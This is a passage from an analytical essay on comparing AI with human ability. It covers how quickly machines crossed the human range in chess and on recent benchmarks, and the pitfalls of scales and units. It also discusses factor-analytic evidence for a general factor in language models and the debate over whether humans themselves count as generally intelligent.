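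Alexander next suggested that evolution built brains for things other than chess. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her expensive computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a building game. She needs a calculator, so she builds a very slow one out of Minecraft blocks. Perhaps people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, and champions have merely found a way to use more of the brain's computing power. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, similarly suggests that even Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated human player ever, may be bad at chess. The ratings are consistent with this. The best program of 2020 was rated 3558, and a player of Carlsen's peak strength would expect to score about one point in fifty games against it.

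If this explanation is right, people should differ widely at chess and very little at things evolution did prepare them for, such as seeing and moving. AI passed quickly through the human range in image recognition, which mildly supports this. Alexander thought driving was a counterexample, because it uses natural abilities and yet self-driving cars had stalled between the worst and the best human drivers. But driving is less natural than he assumed, because people have done it for little more than a century and it also takes judgement about ice and animals.

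Third, a task may consist of several abilities that machines master at different times. Self-driving cars had faster reflexes than people but coped worse with strange conditions, which could average out to a middling driver. Alexander accepted this but found it surprising that the average landed within the human range so often. It is less surprising if scores have a floor and a ceiling. Suppose a task has ten parts, worth ten points each, and every three years a machine jumps from useless to perfect on one of them. Its total then climbs from 10 to 100 over 27 years. If most people score between 30 and 80, the machine spends 15 years among them. Grace (2015) points out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that by the time a machine has the last human skill, it is far beyond people at many of the others.

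The last explanation is that Hofstadter was right and people differ widely in intelligence. Alexander imagined a "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A machine that gained points steadily would then spend most of its time in the human range. This fits the slow crossings only because he chose the numbers to fit them. He looked for support in brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a difference of 450, and the smallest was 550 larger than a large chimpanzee's. Those differences are similar, but the largest human brain was only 1.4 times the size of the smallest, which was 2.1 times the size of the chimpanzee's. Alexander called brain size a very weak proxy for intelligence.

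Practice and uneven abilities together explain most of the slow crossings. Both explanations could hold whether the gap in general intelligence between Einstein and his neighbours is vast or small.

### Crossings since 2023

Recent language models have crossed the range of human ability on some tasks much faster than the game programs did. Three tests have scores for both more and less expert people.

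| Test | Lower human mark | Passed by | Higher human mark | Passed by | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, advanced science | 34%, specialists in other fields | GPT-4, March 2023 | 70%, specialists in the field | o1-preview, September 2024 | 18 |
| MATH, competition problems | 40%, a student who disliked mathematics | GPT-4, March 2023 | 90%, a three-time olympiad gold medallist | o1, September 2024 | 18 |
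| Programming contests | Median entrant on the Codeforces website | o1-preview, September 2024 | Best team at the 2025 university world finals | OpenAI's system, September 2025 | 12 |

David Rein, Betty Li Hou, Asa Cooper Stickland and colleagues wrote the multiple-choice questions in *GPQA* (2023), which cover biology, physics and chemistry and are hard to answer by searching the web. Guessing gets 25 per cent. Skilled people from other fields got 34 per cent after spending more than half an hour on each question with web access, and GPT-4 got 39 per cent. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports 73 per cent for o1-preview and 70 per cent for specialists on a harder selection of the questions, so the specialists and the non-specialists didn't take quite the same test.

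The human scores for MATH come from an earlier paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). Each score comes from one person, who had an hour to solve 20 problems without a calculator. The gold medallist's two errors were both slips in arithmetic. With so few questions, either score could easily be off by ten points.

In programming contests, the time machines took to go from beating most human entrants to beating the best depends on which systems are counted. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) puts o1-preview, released in September 2024, at the 62nd percentile of Codeforces entrants. At the world finals 12 months later, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems, and the best human team solved eleven. The interval is 21 months if it starts with AlphaCode 2, which Google DeepMind built specially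 for such contests and which had beaten an estimated 85 per cent of entrants in December 2023.

A year or two is much closer to Yudkowsky's picture than the half-century that chess took. But none of these crossings starts near the least able person. The lower mark on GPQA is the score of people with advanced training, and most people never enter a programming contest. AI companies also worked hard on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers.

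Estimates of human performance can also change. On ConceptARC, a set of abstract puzzles, people scored 91 per cent in 2023, but later research put the human score at 73 per cent, according to Wikipedia's *Progress in artificial intelligence*. Models from 2025 scored just over 77 per cent, which is above the later human score but well below the earlier one.

Models that cross the range of human ability quickly on separate tests may not cross it quickly overall. Models outscored the specialists on GPQA in 2024, but two years later Toby Walsh was confident that Astra still failed at things an eight-year-old can do. Legg forecasts three to six years between minimal and full AGI, which is in effect an estimate of how long AI will take to go from the level of typical people to that of the best people across all cognitive tasks. That is several times longer than any of the crossings in the table.

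### Units, spending and speed

The distances between people depend on the units, and the same facts can be expressed in different units. In *Performance Trends in AI* (2017), Sarah Constantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, then corrected this. Accuracy can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains in accuracy have to shrink. Progress was roughly steady on a logarithmic scale of errors, where each halving of the error counts as the same step.

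The width of the human range also changes with the scale. On ImageNet, five random guesses all miss the right label 99.5 per cent of the time. The median error rate of the five untrained people was 19 per cent, and the trained person's was 5.1 per cent. The gap between these two human results is 15 per cent of the distance from guessing to the trained person when measured in accuracy, and 44 per cent when measured in the logarithm of the error. The same results are therefore compatible with both Yudkowsky's short stretch and Hofstadter's long one, and we can't tell from them which scale is right.

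Crossing times avoid this problem because they are measured in years rather than units of ability, but they depend on effort and money. Grace estimated that a chess program gains 30 to 60 Elo points each time its hardware doubles. If hardware doubled every two years, it doubled about 24 times during the 49 years in chess. Those doublings would account for between 700 and 1,500 of the roughly 2,100 points, and better programming for the rest. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading AI models had been growing four to five times a year. At that rate, 24 doublings would take at most twelve years, so machines would cross the same range about four times as fast just because companies were spending more.

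Grace also guessed, from the weak link between brain size and intelligence, that doubling a human brain would add something like 300 Elo points. An AI that improved with size in that way could cross the whole range in seven doublings. As Grace says, several steps in that estimate are doubtful, and a correlation among people doesn't show what a bigger brain would do. Still, the estimate illustrates how much the speed of crossing might depend on the type of machine. AI Impacts adds that past crossing times would be a poor guide if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly.

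The choice of human standard matters less if machines cross the human range quickly, because they then meet all the standards at about the same time. Open Philanthropy, a charitable foundation, suggested in a 2016 report on AI forecasts that machines might "woosh" past most definitions of the human level, unless the abilities that matter most for improving AI came last. Chess shows how much the choice can matter when the crossing is slow. An average player has a rating of about 1500 and a professional about 2200, so at a steady pace programs would have passed the average player in about 1973, the professional in about 1990 and the champion in 2006. Anyone asked in 1957 when machines would play at the human level could have given any of those dates and been right.

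If machines moved quickly through the range of human ability, the choice of people would matter less to when they met the standard, but the choice of tasks would still matter. Suppose machines took a year to go from the median person to the best on every task, but reached the median on some tasks decades later than on others. On any one task, they would match the best specialist only a year after the typical adult. But they would meet a standard that included the later tasks decades after one that left them out.

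## Whether general intelligence is one quantity

Yudkowsky and Hofstadter disagreed about how far to the right Einstein belongs on a line of intelligence, but both assumed that one line could hold mice, people and machines. On such a line, any two minds are either equally intelligent or one is more intelligent than the other. The rankings must also be consistent, so if a chimpanzee ranks above a mouse and a person above a chimpanzee, the person must rank above the mouse. Saying that two people are close together on the line further assumes that equal distances on it represent equal differences in intelligence.

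Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, borrows Carnap's distinction between three kinds of concept. A classificatory concept sorts things into groups, as "warm" does. A comparative concept orders them, as "warmer" does, and a quantitative concept assigns them numbers, as temperature does. The *Nature* argument that language models have general intelligence requires only a classificatory concept. "Human-level" is comparative, and the picture of the village idiot standing close to Einstein is quantitative, so it needs the most support.

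### Order, steps and zero

Finishing positions in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which a rise from 10 to 20 is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. But zero is only the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. Length is measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

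An IQ score shows where a person ranks within a population. The publisher of a test typically gives it to a large sample of people, ranks their results, and converts each rank to a score on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who does better than 84 per cent of the sample gets 115, and someone who does better than 97.7 per cent gets 130.

"Twice as intelligent" has no meaning on an IQ scale, because the ratio between two scores depends on the mean and standard deviation the test's publisher chose. A person with an IQ of 140 has twice the score of a person with an IQ of 70. If the publisher had chosen a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, they would score 767 and 300, and the first score would be more than two and a half times the second.

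The spacing of IQ scores is doubtful too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, points out that going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase as going from 85 to 100. The two look equal because the test's publisher spread people's ranks along a bell curve. Intelligence may follow such a curve, but confirming this would require a measure that doesn't assume it. The essay makes a similar point about Elo ratings. If a student's chance of outscoring you on a maths test rises from 50 to 73 to 88 per cent, their rating has gone up by two equal steps, but their mathematical ability may not have.

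### When each is better at something

Even ranking minds by intelligence can be difficult. Suppose three people take a verbal test and a spatial test, and we combine each person's scores in two ways.

| | Verbal | Spatial | Total with equal weights | Total with 30% on verbal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marta | 130 | 90 | 110 | 102 |
| Jonas | 105 | 110 | 107.5 | 108.5 |
| Petra | 100 | 85 | 92.5 | 89.5 |

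Petra scores lower than the other two on both tests, so she ranks last under any non-negative weights. Marta does better than Jonas on the verbal test, and Jonas does better on the other. If the verbal test has weight w and the other has weight 1 − w, Marta's total is 90 + 40w and Jonas's is 110 − 5w, so Marta is ahead when w is more than 4/9 and Jonas when it is less. Their scores give no reason to choose one weight over another.

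Without weights, this ranking leaves some pairs unordered, which makes it a partial order. Adding up weighted scores orders every pair, but the result then depends on the weights, as in the example of translation and navigation.

Pairs like Marta and Jonas become very common as the list of abilities grows. When two people picked at random are compared on ten abilities that all correlate with each other at 0.5, the differences between their scores follow a bell curve with the same correlations. The chance that the first person is ahead on all ten is then 1 in 11, as in the example of ten medians, and the second person has the same chance. So only 2 pairs in 11 can be ranked without choosing how to weight the abilities. If the abilities were independent, it would be 1 pair in 512.

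In *Universal Intelligence*, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) tried to avoid arbitrary weights. They define an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of the rewards it can expect in every environment that a computer could generate. Each environment has a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. This gives every agent a single score. But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so choosing a language also sets the weights. Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that any agent a computer could run can be given a score close to the maximum by choosing a suitable language.

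Joseph Chen's own definition has a similar difficulty. Chen equates intelligence with the ability to predict the future accurately together with the ability to benefit from the predictions. If one person predicts well but uses the predictions badly, and another does the reverse, comparing their intelligence requires deciding how much each ability counts.

### Why different totals usually agree

For people, the choice of weights matters less than Marta and Jonas suggest, because scores on mental tests are correlated. Charles Spearman reported this in 1904. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) gives the average correlation between tests as about 0.45 to 0.50.

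Two researchers who disagree completely about which abilities matter can still rank people in much the same order if the abilities are correlated. For example, if one averages five standardized abilities, the other averages five different ones, and every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, then each average has a variance of (1 + 4 × 0.5)/5 = 0.6 and the covariance between the two is 0.5. The averages therefore correlate at 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. If each researcher used twenty abilities, the correlation would be 0.95.

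*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites research in which independently designed sets of tests produced general factors that correlated above 0.95 with each other. It also cites evidence that people's scores on the general factor predict their education, health and job performance. These findings strongly support ranking people on one scale, because the ranking barely depends on who designs the tests and is useful for predicting outcomes beyond them.

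Psychologists extract the general factor, g, from a table of correlations:

1. They give several tests to many people and calculate the correlation between each pair of tests.
2. They suppose that each score has a common part and a part specific to the test, Xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ. The number λᵢ is the loading of test i, which expresses how closely scores on it follow g.
3. If the specific parts have nothing to do with each other, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ.
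4. They look for the loadings that come closest to the observed correlations.
5. The square of a loading is the share of the variance on that test that g accounts for, and averaging the squares gives the share for the whole set.

Suppose vocabulary and number series correlate at 0.56, vocabulary and mental rotation at 0.48, and number series and mental rotation at 0.42. A single factor, g, reproduces these correlations exactly if its loadings on vocabulary, number series and mental rotation are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The squared loadings are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, so g accounts for about half of the variance in the three tests. This is typical of people, for whom Ilić and Gignac give a range of 40 to 50 per cent. With only three tests, we can nearly always find loadings that fit, so we need at least four to show that one factor isn't enough.

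### The same correlations without a common cause

On a test with a g loading of 0.7, g accounts for about half of the variance in scores. Among people with exactly the same g, scores still have a standard deviation of about 11 points on an IQ-style scale.

g also describes only how people differ. If every adult understood speech equally well, a test of understanding speech would not correlate with anything, and g would leave it out. Yet understanding speech takes a great deal of intelligence, and engineers worked on it for decades. A list of what distinguishes people from each other can therefore omit most of what they have in common.

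The correlations also don't prove that people have a single underlying capacity. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that they can arise without one. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, unrelated processes, and each test draws on a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250 processes, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Factor analysis will find a g that accounts for half of the variance, although with ten tests, only about one of the 1,000 processes is used by all of them.

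Krakauer mentions two newer explanations. According to mutualism, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary finds reading easier, learns facts by reading, and can use those facts to reason. According to process overlap theory, different tests draw on overlapping sets of mental processes, and a weakness in a widely used one, such as controlling attention, lowers a person's scores on many tests.

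In Thomson's theory and the two newer ones, the correlations, which Krakauer calls psychometric g, are real, but no single capacity, or psychological g, causes them. In these theories, g is like a price index, which summarises prices but doesn't cause them.

Why people's abilities correlate matters little for ranking people, but it affects what we can expect of machines. If the abilities correlate because children's skills support each other as they grow up, a machine that acquires its skills in another way may not have the same pattern. We therefore need new measurements to find out whether language models' abilities share a general factor.

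### One factor or three

The first such studies of language models treated each model as a person taking a set of tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56, slightly higher than among people, but three factors described the scores better than one. The factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, accounted for 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variance respectively (82 per cent in total, before rounding).

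Instruction tuning, which is extra training to follow requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). This is hard to reconcile with a single ability that training can only raise or lower. However, the sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted the data rather poorly. The factors' names are also imprecise. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the "comprehension" factor includes tasks that Burnell had labelled as knowledge, common sense and deductive reasoning.

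Ilić and Gignac had far more data. They began with 3,862 models, removed near copies, and analysed 591 on twelve tests. The average correlation was 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, more than is usual for people. A smaller factor linked the tests of knowledge and reading. Part of the difference between people and models arises because models don't get tired and can take longer tests, which have less random error. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. None of the twelve tests measured spatial ability, which may also have made the general factor look stronger.

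The two studies' results differ partly because they used different tests. The *ADELE technical blog* observes that factor analysis works only if the tests cover most of the relevant abilities, and that psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for people. Nobody has yet assembled one for machines.

Ilić and Gignac also separate generality from level of ability. In people, the correlations between tests appear at all levels of ability, so Gignac and a colleague had earlier proposed using "general" for the correlations themselves. In that sense, a group of machines could have a very strong general factor even if each were far less able than a child. Ilić and Gignac avoided the term AGI for their factor, partly because they weren't sure whether the models showed intelligence or only achievement, like that of a student who has learned a great deal but struggles with anything new.

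### Epoch AI's index and what it leaves out

The best-known single scale for AI is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from 41 benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. It estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, so that the expected score is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is a positive number that expresses how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. Leaving aside guesses, a model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half marks. The method can also compare models that never took the same test. If one model took an easy test alongside an old model and a hard test alongside a new one, its results link the two.

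The scale has no natural zero or unit. As *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If the curve is right, a model at 170 would be as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but calling it 13 per cent more capable than GPT-5 would make no sense. Epoch AI calls a value on the index "an abstract number" and offers a chart that converts it into expected scores on each benchmark.

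The case for such an index is that models mostly rank similarly across benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs within a category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories, so a model's rank in one subject is a fairly good guide to its rank in another. The Rosetta Stone method also showed a steady rise in capability over time, although it didn't use the models' release dates.

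Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index leaves out. It uses principal component analysis, a relative of factor analysis that finds the weighted total of benchmark scores that varies most across models. That total captured about half of the variance in the scores, and all its weights were positive. A second, weaker component was high for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on this component, the "Claudiness" of the title, were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 scored lowest.

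Epoch AI suggests two explanations for the main component. In a "deep" world, one ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a company that improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies pay for each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the second component as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. The component was also only borderline statistically significant.

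If one ability determines how well a model does on every task, the model's index also predicts how well it will do at work that nobody trained it for. A high index is much less informative about such work if companies have built up each skill separately.

### Ability, age and training data

Later studies have mostly found a strong general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models, and *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 open-weight models.

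| Study | Models | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell, Hao and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | A general factor, 66%, and a smaller one |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90%, or 77% after allowing for release dates |
| Hardy and colleagues | over 4,000 | 6 | A general factor and a separate one for each test |

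These percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers include, so they don't measure how general AI is. Suppose that scores in history and programming don't correlate among models of the same generation. If two equally large generations are combined, and the newer one averages two standard deviations higher on both tests, the correlation in the combined group is 0.5, about the same as between two mental tests in people. Similarly, arithmetic scores and shoe size would correlate strongly in a group of children aged 6 to 16, because both increase with age.

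Epoch AI acknowledges this problem in its own correlations. One of its benchmarks has results for models from 2019 to 2025, and nearly any other test would rank models that far apart in the same order. To reduce the effect, Krakauer estimated how fast scores on each benchmark rose over time and compared only the differences from that trend. His main component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variance, down from 90, so the general factor does not come only from newer models being better.

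Krakauer's evidence that the factor is weakening is much less secure. On four benchmarks, the main component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 per cent among those from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, which allow at most three components, so the largest must account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random.

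He also removed the main component from five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and that all ten averaged −0.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor, but the average results almost entirely from the arithmetic of removing the component. The five benchmarks had nearly equal weights in the component, so what remains of each model's five scores has to add up to about zero. Five equally variable quantities that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Two tests of difficult mathematics and science still correlated at 0.59, and a test of school arithmetic correlated at 0.53 with one of short programs.

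Hardy and colleagues found that the general factor rose reliably with the number of parameters, while most of the factors specific to one test barely changed. The general factor could still be real, because a larger model may be better at everything, just as better nutrition might improve both a child's memory and reasoning. Shared training data is a more serious alternative explanation than size. Krakauer points out that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text and work to raise scores on well-known benchmarks. Two skills may then correlate because the same companies bought better data for both.

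Hardy and colleagues also found signs that training can trade one skill for another. Models tuned to follow instructions did better on a test of that skill, but relatively worse on one that includes solving murder mysteries. Nobody assigned the tuning at random, so other differences between the models may explain this. A better test would be to train copies of one model on a single skill and see which other skills improve. Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. But outsiders don't know what the companies trained their models on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model.

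### Gaps that a common factor hides

Models can show a strong general factor and still have very uneven abilities, because correlations don't depend on average scores. Suppose three models score 50, 70 and 90 on questions in text and 10, 30 and 50 on the same questions in pictures. The correlation is perfect and one factor accounts for all the variance, yet every model scores 40 points lower with pictures. If people score 80 on both, the best model is 10 points above them on text and 30 points below them on pictures.

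Haznitrama and colleagues found something close to this. They tested ten models from 2025 on puzzles adapted from tests for people. In one, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. With only pictures of the boxes, people scored between 0.88 and 0.96, while GPT-5 scored 0.63, even though it had a record of its earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.99 when the researchers added a text description. People mainly had difficulty remembering where they had looked, while models had trouble using information they already had.

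On pattern puzzles written in symbols, GPT-5 got 54 per cent right and people got 43, but people did better on the version with boxes. Only nine people took the symbol version, so the difference there may be partly chance. If it is real, no single index can describe both results. Under Epoch AI's formula, whoever has the higher capability has the higher expected score on every benchmark, so it cannot predict that GPT-5 will do better on symbols and people on boxes.

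Newer models still have uneven results. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, a test of workplace automation. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests operating a computer, and 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the model works by typing commands.

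Percentages from different tests have no common unit, and a test writer can lower any score by adding harder questions, so Astra's scores don't show that it is more than twice as good at mathematics as at automation. Comparing Astra with people is more useful. Hardly anyone can solve even one Tier 4 problem, so Astra is ahead of nearly everybody on that test. We would need office workers' scores to make the same comparison on AutomationBench. Without them, we can't tell whether 41.4 per cent is better or worse than a competent employee would score.

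*Humanity's First Exam* gives clearer evidence of a gap, because its questions are easy for people. Kelly and colleagues found that errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, and that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. They built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so it can't show how common such failures are in ordinary use. It does show that a model can prove theorems that almost no human could prove and still misread a simple picture.

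### What a single score can be used for

A single score is most useful for comparing machines with other machines over long periods. Benchmarks go out of date within a few years as models reach full marks, and an index can link old benchmarks to new ones. Its results don't depend much on which benchmarks it includes. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with a measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions. Its estimate of how fast an ageing model loses ground to better ones changed by only about 3 per cent between the two measures.

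The index is less useful for choosing between the best models. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the leaderboard's average, about 90 per cent of the models at the top of the leaderboard stayed in the top tenth. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 per cent stayed in the top 1 per cent. Small differences at the top come largely from noise, the mix of tests and how each model's makers tuned it.

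A single score can also be a poor guide to performance on a particular kind of task. Epoch AI found that its index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks that go into it, but the lowest correlation was 0.46. An employer whose work resembled the benchmark with the lowest correlation would do better to test the models on the work itself.

Some scales for machines don't include people. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) ranks AI agents on computer-science tasks by whether, and by how much, they beat code written by humans. Its scale has an older model at 0 and Claude Opus 5.5 at the top, but the human code has no score because it can't beat itself. Readers can learn which agent is ahead and on which tasks it beats the human code, but the scale doesn't show how far the agent is above or below a programmer.

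Putting people on such a scale requires choosing how much weight to give each ability, as well as testing them. If a machine is better than a typical adult at some things and worse at others, its total will be higher than the adult's under some weights and lower under others, as with Marta's and Jonas's totals. The total supports calling the machine human-level only if it at least matches the adult's under every reasonable choice of weights. This is guaranteed when the machine does at least as well on every ability, but then the separate scores already show that it is at the human level.

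## Whether people are general, and whether learning is the better standard

A machine could match a typical adult on every ability and still not be general, if people are not general either. *Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) imagines a company that announces a new AI. A customer finds that it can't multiply 317 by 913 or memorise a phone number, and the company answers that its AI is human-level and that most people can't do those things either. The example slightly understates people's abilities, since they can usually memorise a phone number, but it would be odd to call such a machine general.

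Yampolskiy argues that "human-level" and "general" name different things:

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.
2. Machines have learned tasks that no unaided human can learn.
3. So people are not general.
4. So a machine limited to what people can do would be human-level without being general.

He has good examples for step 2. Programs have learned to estimate a person's face from a voice recording, to recover passwords from the sound of typing, and to tell from a photograph of the retina whether someone smokes. He takes others from François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests. For example, people looking for the longest route around a set of towns, instead of the shortest, do worse than a program that always goes to the farthest town next. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a later version of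 the paper, adds the mathematician Richard Hamming's remark that dogs can smell odours we can't, so it shouldn't surprise us if "there are thoughts we cannot think".

Step 1 is the weak point because it pools the abilities of all agents, including animals and machines. Even humankind working together would fail that standard, and an agent could stop being general without changing, just because somebody built a better learner. Yampolskiy accepts that AGI and superintelligence are the same under his definition. He is free to use the word that way, but people who say a neighbour has general intelligence don't mean that the neighbour can identify passwords by sound.

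### Specialists without knowing it

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, reach the same conclusion from evolution in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving about and planning, and bad at most other things. They say we feel general because we rarely notice the tasks that are beyond us.

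They consider two reasons for calling people general. The first is that an educated adult can do many kinds of things. They reply that most such adults can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that people can specialise in anything. They reply, much as Newman did, that even Magnus Carlsen is bad at chess compared with a program that isn't hard to write.

Both replies are about level of ability, not generality. Carlsen learned chess, and losing to a computer doesn't change that. Echolocation, another of their examples, is more relevant because it is a different kind of ability. But some blind people have learned to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, though far less precisely than bats. The examples show that human abilities are often far from the best possible, and sometimes poor, but not that their range is narrow.

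Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to do better than humans at any task they can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how fast the system learns. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a machine that devotes all its resources to predicting how proteins fold should do that better than one that also has to fold laundry.

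They want a definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and they reject most existing definitions for failing to meet one of these criteria. In their view, the definition in OpenAI's Charter can't be assessed because the list of valuable tasks never stops growing. Their own definition has a similar problem, because they leave open what counts as useful, and how fast a system learns depends on which tasks it has to learn. They also don't say which humans the system must exceed. If the system must be able to overtake the best person at every task, their definition is a slightly harder version of the pooled standard that allows time for learning.

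### The exchange between LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025, after LeCun said in an interview that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Demis Hassabis replied on social media that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He wrote that brains are "extremely general". Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed with Hassabis.

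Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learner can beat any other on average across every conceivable problem. For example, if a learner has to guess the next digit in a string of zeros and ones, and every possible string counts equally, then half of the strings that begin in a given way continue with a zero and half with a one. Every method of guessing is therefore right half the time. But the real world has regularities, and a learner suited to them can do well on a great many problems that actually arise.

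Hassabis regards brains as approximate Turing machines, so he thinks they could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine is an abstract computer, described by Alan Turing, that can carry out any calculation that follows definite rules if it has enough time and memory. Hassabis also thought it amazing that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

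LeCun answered that they disagreed mostly about vocabulary, and that he objected to using "general" for "human-level". He granted that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could in theory compute anything. In practice, he said, people are hopelessly inefficient at nearly all computational problems. He supported this with a calculation:

1. One optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^1,000,000 possible signals, or about 10^301,030.
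2. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to every signal, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks.
3. A brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections. At 32 bits each, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits describe all of them.
4. So brains can carry out at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different tasks, which is a vanishingly small share of the total.

The arithmetic is right, but if being general required doing all of these tasks, no machine would be general either. A computer with a billion times as much memory as the brain could carry out at most 2^(3.2 × 10²⁴) of them, which is still a vanishingly small share. Most of the tasks are random lists of answers. Writing one down would take about 10^301,030 bits, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could set such a task.

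An older example of LeCun's, which Yampolskiy quotes, shows another limit on people's generality. Suppose someone cut a baby's optic nerve and reconnected the fibres in a fixed random order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring points of the image. A neural network that connects every input to every unit would learn the scrambled pictures exactly as well as normal ones. But it usually needs more examples to learn normal pictures than a network that starts by comparing neighbours, so people learn faster by giving up some generality.

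The best answer to LeCun is that "general" means as general as people are, not able to do everything possible. Chollet uses the word this way, defining generality by the tasks that fit within human experience. He admits that this is general only "in a limited sense" and reserves "universality" for something broader. Goldfeder and colleagues call this a contradiction in terms, but Chollet's usage matches ordinary English. People call a shop a general store if it sells most of what a village needs, even though it doesn't sell everything.

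If LeCun is right, people are no longer the standard examples of general intelligence, and the argument that a definition must include them loses its first premise. But he objects only to the "general" in AGI, and has said that we can talk about rat-level, cat-level and human-level intelligence. His objection doesn't settle which humans set the human level.

### Is "human-level" like Russell's set?

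In 2026 a contributor to LessWrong made the stronger claim that human-level intelligence is a logical impossibility, like the set Bertrand Russell described in 1901. Russell's set consists of all sets that do not contain themselves. It would contain itself if and only if it did not, which is a contradiction.

Mathematicians removed the contradiction by restricting which descriptions can define a set. They start from an existing set A and pick out the members that have a property P, which gives {x ∈ A : P(x)}, rather than collecting everything that has P. The contributor wants people who discuss AI likewise to start from a known domain, such as office work.

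In the contributor's analogy to Russell's paradox, people can think about how they think and learn how to learn, and each such reflection is a new ability, so a list of human abilities could never be complete. But an endless list can be well defined, as the list of even numbers is. Self-reference is usually harmless too, since a library catalogue can list itself. To be paradoxical in Russell's way, "human-level" would have to involve a task that people can do only if they can't do it, and the contributor doesn't give one.

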